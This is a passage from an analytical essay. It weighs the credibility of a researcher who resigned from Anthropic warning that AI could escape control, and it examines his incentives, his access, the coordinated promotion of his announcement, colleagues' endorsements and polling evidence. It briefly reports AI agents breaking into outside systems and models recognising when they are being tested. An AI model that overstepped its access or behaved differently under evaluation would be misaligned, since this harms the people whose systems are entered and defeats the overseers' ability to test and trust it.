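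Some of his other beliefs changed. Models improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected. He had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. He told his interviewer that his years at OpenAI had felt like a "warm-up". He found Anthropic's efforts earnest, but came to think that no company could responsibly build AGI without government intervention or an agreed slowdown. When TIME asked whether he regretted his own part in the work, he said "Definitely", according to the reprint in The Bhutanese, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

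Of these changes, only the one about companies draws much on his experience inside them, since anyone could watch the models improve and governments hesitate. Coxon had worked at a company known for caution, thought its people meant what they said, and still concluded that good intentions were not enough. That is some evidence against the hope that a careful company will solve the problem, although he was there for only a few months.

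Goertzel goes further and says that Coxon took these jobs to change the companies from within, as the career advisers at 80,000 Hours recommend. The record doesn't support this well. Coxon spent his time making models more capable, and he carried on after a friend tried to persuade him to stop, arguing that pretraining could be dangerous for the world. Will DePue, who worked with him at OpenAI, called him a "normal researcher" and did not remember him as especially vocal about safety.

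Coxon's departure is a little more informative because he had worried for about three years while doing work he might have been expected to avoid, so one question is what became worse. He told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave, and that things were speeding up and were not under control. He also said it takes time "to fully internalize emotionally" that the whole thing may go wrong. If that was the main reason, he had come to feel what he already believed, and listeners learn less from his resignation than from that of a researcher who came across a new fact.

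### The shares he lost and the shares he kept

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, so he left without owning any. Goertzel found reports of his time there ranging from six weeks to four months. Townhall quotes the writer Jordan Schachtel, who had dated a photograph of Coxon at a machine-learning conference to 8 July and said he could prove that Coxon was at Anthropic for less than two months. A conference photograph is weak evidence of when someone changed jobs, and RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help* (2026), which is hostile to Coxon, also puts his time there at about four months. Anthropic could settle the matter by giving his dates of employment.

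His start date affects how much he gave up by resigning. If he started in early May, his first shares would have vested in early November, two months after he resigned. If he started after the conference, they would have vested in January 2027 at the earliest, four months after he resigned. The date also affects how much he could know about the company. Some readers probably thought he knew it very well, because Fortune's headline for the Associated Press story referred to "3 years of working at the lab". Those three years covered both companies, and he spent most of them at OpenAI.

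Nobody has published how many shares Coxon would have received, but they may have been worth a lot, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $2 trillion. But he gave up pay he had not yet earned, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares he already owned, which made up most of his family's wealth. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, which may cost him more than the shares, because he also gave up the salary he could have earned at another AI company.

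RedState drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that without vested shares he had "no financial skin in the game" at Anthropic. He indeed had no Anthropic fortune to lose, but he also had none to protect by talking up the technology. As he told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

He still owns shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public. People who think that talk of extinction is advertising can fairly point out that he would benefit from it through those shares. But his requests make this motive unlikely. He told TIME that the leading companies should, at a minimum, agree not to use their powerful internal models to speed up the development of the next ones. Agreeing to that would probably lower the value of OpenAI's shares. It would also be odd to promote OpenAI by naming it in the accusation.

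The attention he gained is harder to weigh, because only the attention he could have foreseen bears on his sincerity. His best guide was the response to Leike and Sharma, which was a small fraction of the attention he received, and he said the reaction surprised him. He expected some attention, since he had briefed a national newspaper. He told WIRED that he might next write independent commentary or work for an auditing or regulatory body. Gizmodo remarked that he would have more choices than he had the week before. He now also has a reason to keep the public interested in his subject, and listeners should consider this when judging his later statements.

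### What he had seen

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, asked on the All-In podcast what Coxon had brought forward. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that takes Sacks's side, answers that Coxon produced no memo, no data and no hidden incident, and that the press treated a forecast as a disclosure. Coxon would accept part of this, since he rejects the label of whistleblower on the grounds that he was saying in public what researchers say to each other in private, not revealing company secrets. But he didn't make only forecasts, and his jobs left him much better placed to know about some of his claims than others.

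| What Coxon said | What it concerns | What his jobs allowed him to observe |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Colleagues' opinions | He talked to them at two companies |
| Models know when people are testing them | How present models behave | He called it a daily fact of the work |
| He has not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors | One company's conduct | A few months there, outside the safety teams |
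| Companies under pressure to race have to cut corners | Future conduct | Little beyond what any observer of competition can see |
| Things could be out of control by the end of 2027 | The future of AI | Early sight of new models, but no view of 2027 |

Coxon's statement about Anthropic's conduct would have surprised most of his audience more than any other. When WIRED asked whether the company was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, reports from the same interview that he considered Anthropic the most responsible of the companies. This is hard to reconcile with "Neither company is acting responsibly" in his thread, unless he meant that taking part in the race is irresponsible however careful a company is. That seems to be his view, and it is coherent, but a reader who saw only the thread would probably have imagined that the companies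 were skipping tests.

Coxon's favorable comments about Anthropic deserve more trust than his accusation because they come from a critic. Someone who has just resigned in protest has a strong incentive to report any misconduct he knows of, so his answer is decent evidence that there was no scandal known throughout the company. But he worked in pretraining for a few months and might not have heard about a rushed safety test, so his answer is poor evidence about what happened in the safety teams.

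Some of his less famous remarks are more useful. He told Axios that Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped its people justify pushing ahead. He told TIME that colleagues discussed the dangers openly at Anthropic, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because frequent leaks made frank discussion difficult. He thought many more people at OpenAI were there for the money or had not considered the stakes. He had recently worked at both companies, so he could make a comparison that few others could. But these are impressions, and he had chosen to leave one company for the other.

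Coxon also said that he talked to many colleagues before leaving, and that they broadly agreed the industry's course was very risky. They stayed, he said, because they thought the race would go on anyway and the best thing they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. If he is right, most employees' silence is weak evidence that they are content. But people who are thinking of resigning tend to talk to colleagues who will understand, so his sample may be as skewed as any other former insider's.

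Forlini complained that Coxon alarmed the public without telling it what to do, which is a reasonable objection to the thread. Coxon said a little more in interviews. He wanted an agreement on self-improving models, and Shea (2026), in *Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction*, reports that he told Fox News people were "begging" for regulation. His forecast for 2027 is near enough to check, but he said only that things "could" be out of control by then, so he would not quite be proved wrong if they weren't.

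### Who helped with the announcement

Critics said almost at once that Coxon's resignation was a planned campaign. Parts of this are certainly true. Gizmodo noted that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before he posted his thread. Amuse on X puts the newspaper's story at 7.46 pm Eastern time and the thread at 8.04 pm, and thinks the paper published a few minutes early by mistake. Within about 15 minutes, three prominent advocates of AI regulation had shared the thread: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Kokotajlo. Coxon had almost no followers, so they were unlikely to have found it by chance.

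Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and that they amplified what he wrote. This adequately explains the quick reposts. Briefing a newspaper under embargo before an announcement is also ordinary practice.

Coxon's answer to a question about outside help is more troublesome. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon replied, "Not at all." On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with him. Its evidence was an email in which the firm tried to book an interview for him on 9 September, the day he spoke to Baier, and the accounts of two people with direct knowledge of the arrangement. The firm also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, the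 best-known advocate of halting AI development. According to RedState, it had booked interviews in advance for Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

He gave the Washington Post a more careful answer, saying that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement *before* posting it and that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. This is compatible with an email from the following day, whereas "Not at all" conflicts with it if the report is correct and he knew what the firm was doing. He may have thought Baier was asking about his decision to resign. Even so, by his own account he had consulted people in the AI safety community and enlisted friends to spread the thread, so the short answer gave viewers a false picture.

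A listener should therefore trust his unsupported word a little less, especially about how his message spreads. But several of his colleagues confirmed what he said they believe, and, as Asianet Newsable points out, the Pirate Wires report did not dispute his claims about AI. The help he received matters more for anyone counting warnings, because Coxon, Kokotajlo and Soares were all in the news that week with similar warnings, and a listener who thought the three were unconnected would have overestimated the evidence.

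Theories of wider coordination rely on funding links. Amuse on X lists grants recommended in 2025 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn. They include $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Because they share a funder, these organisations probably know each other and share opinions, and they would be unlikely to deny it.

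The critics also disagree about what the campaign was for. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, quoted in Townhall, thought the aim was to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Others suspected a plot to win rules that would favour the biggest companies, and Townhall itself called fear a "genius marketing tactic" for the companies. An investor in Anthropic might want favourable rules or good marketing, but would have no reason to want AI regulated out of existence. The speed of the reposts fits all of these theories as well as it fits Coxon's own account, so each theory needs its own evidence.

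### Who agreed with him, and about what

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the thread 83 minutes after it appeared. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, also supported Coxon. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but Benton had left in late August. The endorsements are strong evidence for Coxon's claim that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger was describing his own belief when he wrote "we really do earnestly believe" it, so listeners no longer have to take Coxon's word for that claim.

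They support the forecast less well. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was for the next decade, which runs to 2036. Coxon's sentence said "by the end of the decade", which most people would read as 2030. Hubinger told readers that Coxon was correct, which is loosely true, since something with a small probability "could" happen by 2030. But someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance by 2036 might put the chance by 2030 at 2 per cent. A reader who concluded from the two statements that Anthropic's head of alignment science expected disaster within four years would be badly wrong.

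These judgments about the danger are also not independent. Hubinger has published since 2019 on how advanced AI might deceive its makers, so his alarm was not new. Benton and Coxon have known each other since they were teenagers on the same six-person British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. All of them worked for the same company and read the same arguments. By Goldman's reasoning about disciples, their agreement therefore adds little support for the forecast.

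Most of the well-known researchers who left with a warning had worked on safety, but Coxon came from a different part of the company. TIME took his departure as a sign that concern had spread to the people who make models more capable. One researcher can't show that, particularly one who was already interested in AI risk, having read Bostrom at school. The evidence would be stronger if several pretraining researchers with no earlier interest in the subject had said the same.

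Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. That goes well beyond anything Coxon reported about the company's conduct. Hubinger was also in a far better position to know, because making such a plan is close to the centre of his job. His reply is therefore a better source on Anthropic than the resignation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to the Hindustan Times profile. Chief executives rarely say this about someone who has just accused their company of gambling with people's lives. But Amodei's high estimate of the risk was already public, and he and Coxon had both signed the July statement on slowing AI development, so his agreement about the danger was predictable. It also served him to some extent, since the alternative was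 a public quarrel about safety shortly before a share sale. Agreement with the charge that Anthropic was not acting responsibly would have been more surprising, but his remark leaves unclear whether he accepted it.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. A slowdown in AI would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, so his objection was predictable too. But he was right to judge Coxon's courage separately from his claims.

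### Why polls can't measure his effect

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. It is much harder to tell whether Coxon changed public opinion. In Reuters/Ipsos polling in October 2026, Americans were about as afraid of losing control of AI as they had been in August 2025, more than a year before he resigned, so the poll gives no evidence that his thread caused a widespread, lasting rise in fear.

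But the poll doesn't rule out an effect either. Fear may have fallen during the year and then risen again in September, or it may have risen in September and faded within weeks, as the advantage of a credible speaker tends to do. Many people may also have been afraid already. And an effect that matters politically can be too small for a poll to detect. Suppose 60 million American adults saw the posts and one in ten of them became afraid as a result. That would be 6 million people, but it would raise the national figure by only about 2 percentage points, and two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by 4 points through chance alone.

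Other events also make it impossible to attribute any change to him. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and about a week after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained access to outside systems. In the week before he posted, OpenAI told reporters that its latest model was AGI, Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, on the day Coxon resigned. Amodei's essay on slowing the frontier appeared in the same months. A person who told a pollster in late September that AI was frightening could have been responding to any of these events.

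Newspaper endorsements came out on different days, which helped Knight and Chiang measure their effect, but Coxon's thread spread nationwide in one night. A pollster could compare people who saw it with people who did not, but those who saw it presumably follow AI news more closely and may already have been more worried.

The best-documented change in American opinion that year was on a related subject, data centres. Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found opinion turning in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both put opposition to a local data centre at 71 per cent or more. This trend began half a year before Coxon's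 thread, so he can't have caused it, though it may have helped him find an audience. The questions were about building and electricity bills, and someone can oppose a data centre down the road without having any opinion on extinction, so these figures are not evidence of support for his warning.

### Experiments with messages and messengers

An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning people to messages. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich did this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout.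 So a warning like Coxon's can probably raise fear of catastrophe, at least for a few minutes, whoever gives it. Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not the speaker, so their results can't show whether his standing as a former insider helped.

Researchers in Bonn varied who spoke about AI and found that it made little difference whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist. This suggests we should not assume that credentials persuade people. But both speakers were outsiders, and neither was speaking against an employer, an interest or a former opinion, so the result does not count against the attribution account.

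Researchers could run a closer test by showing everyone Coxon's thread and varying only the description of its writer, who would be presented as a lifelong critic of AI, an employee who still works at the company, or a former employee who gave up shares. Some readers of the former employee's version would also learn that he had worried about AI since school and had help in spreading his message. Comparing them with the other readers of that version would show how much of his influence depends on people mistaking him for a convert. Petty and colleagues' method of pairing strong arguments with weak ones would show whether readers were judging the argument or only the writer, and a second questionnaire a month later would show whether any effect lasted.
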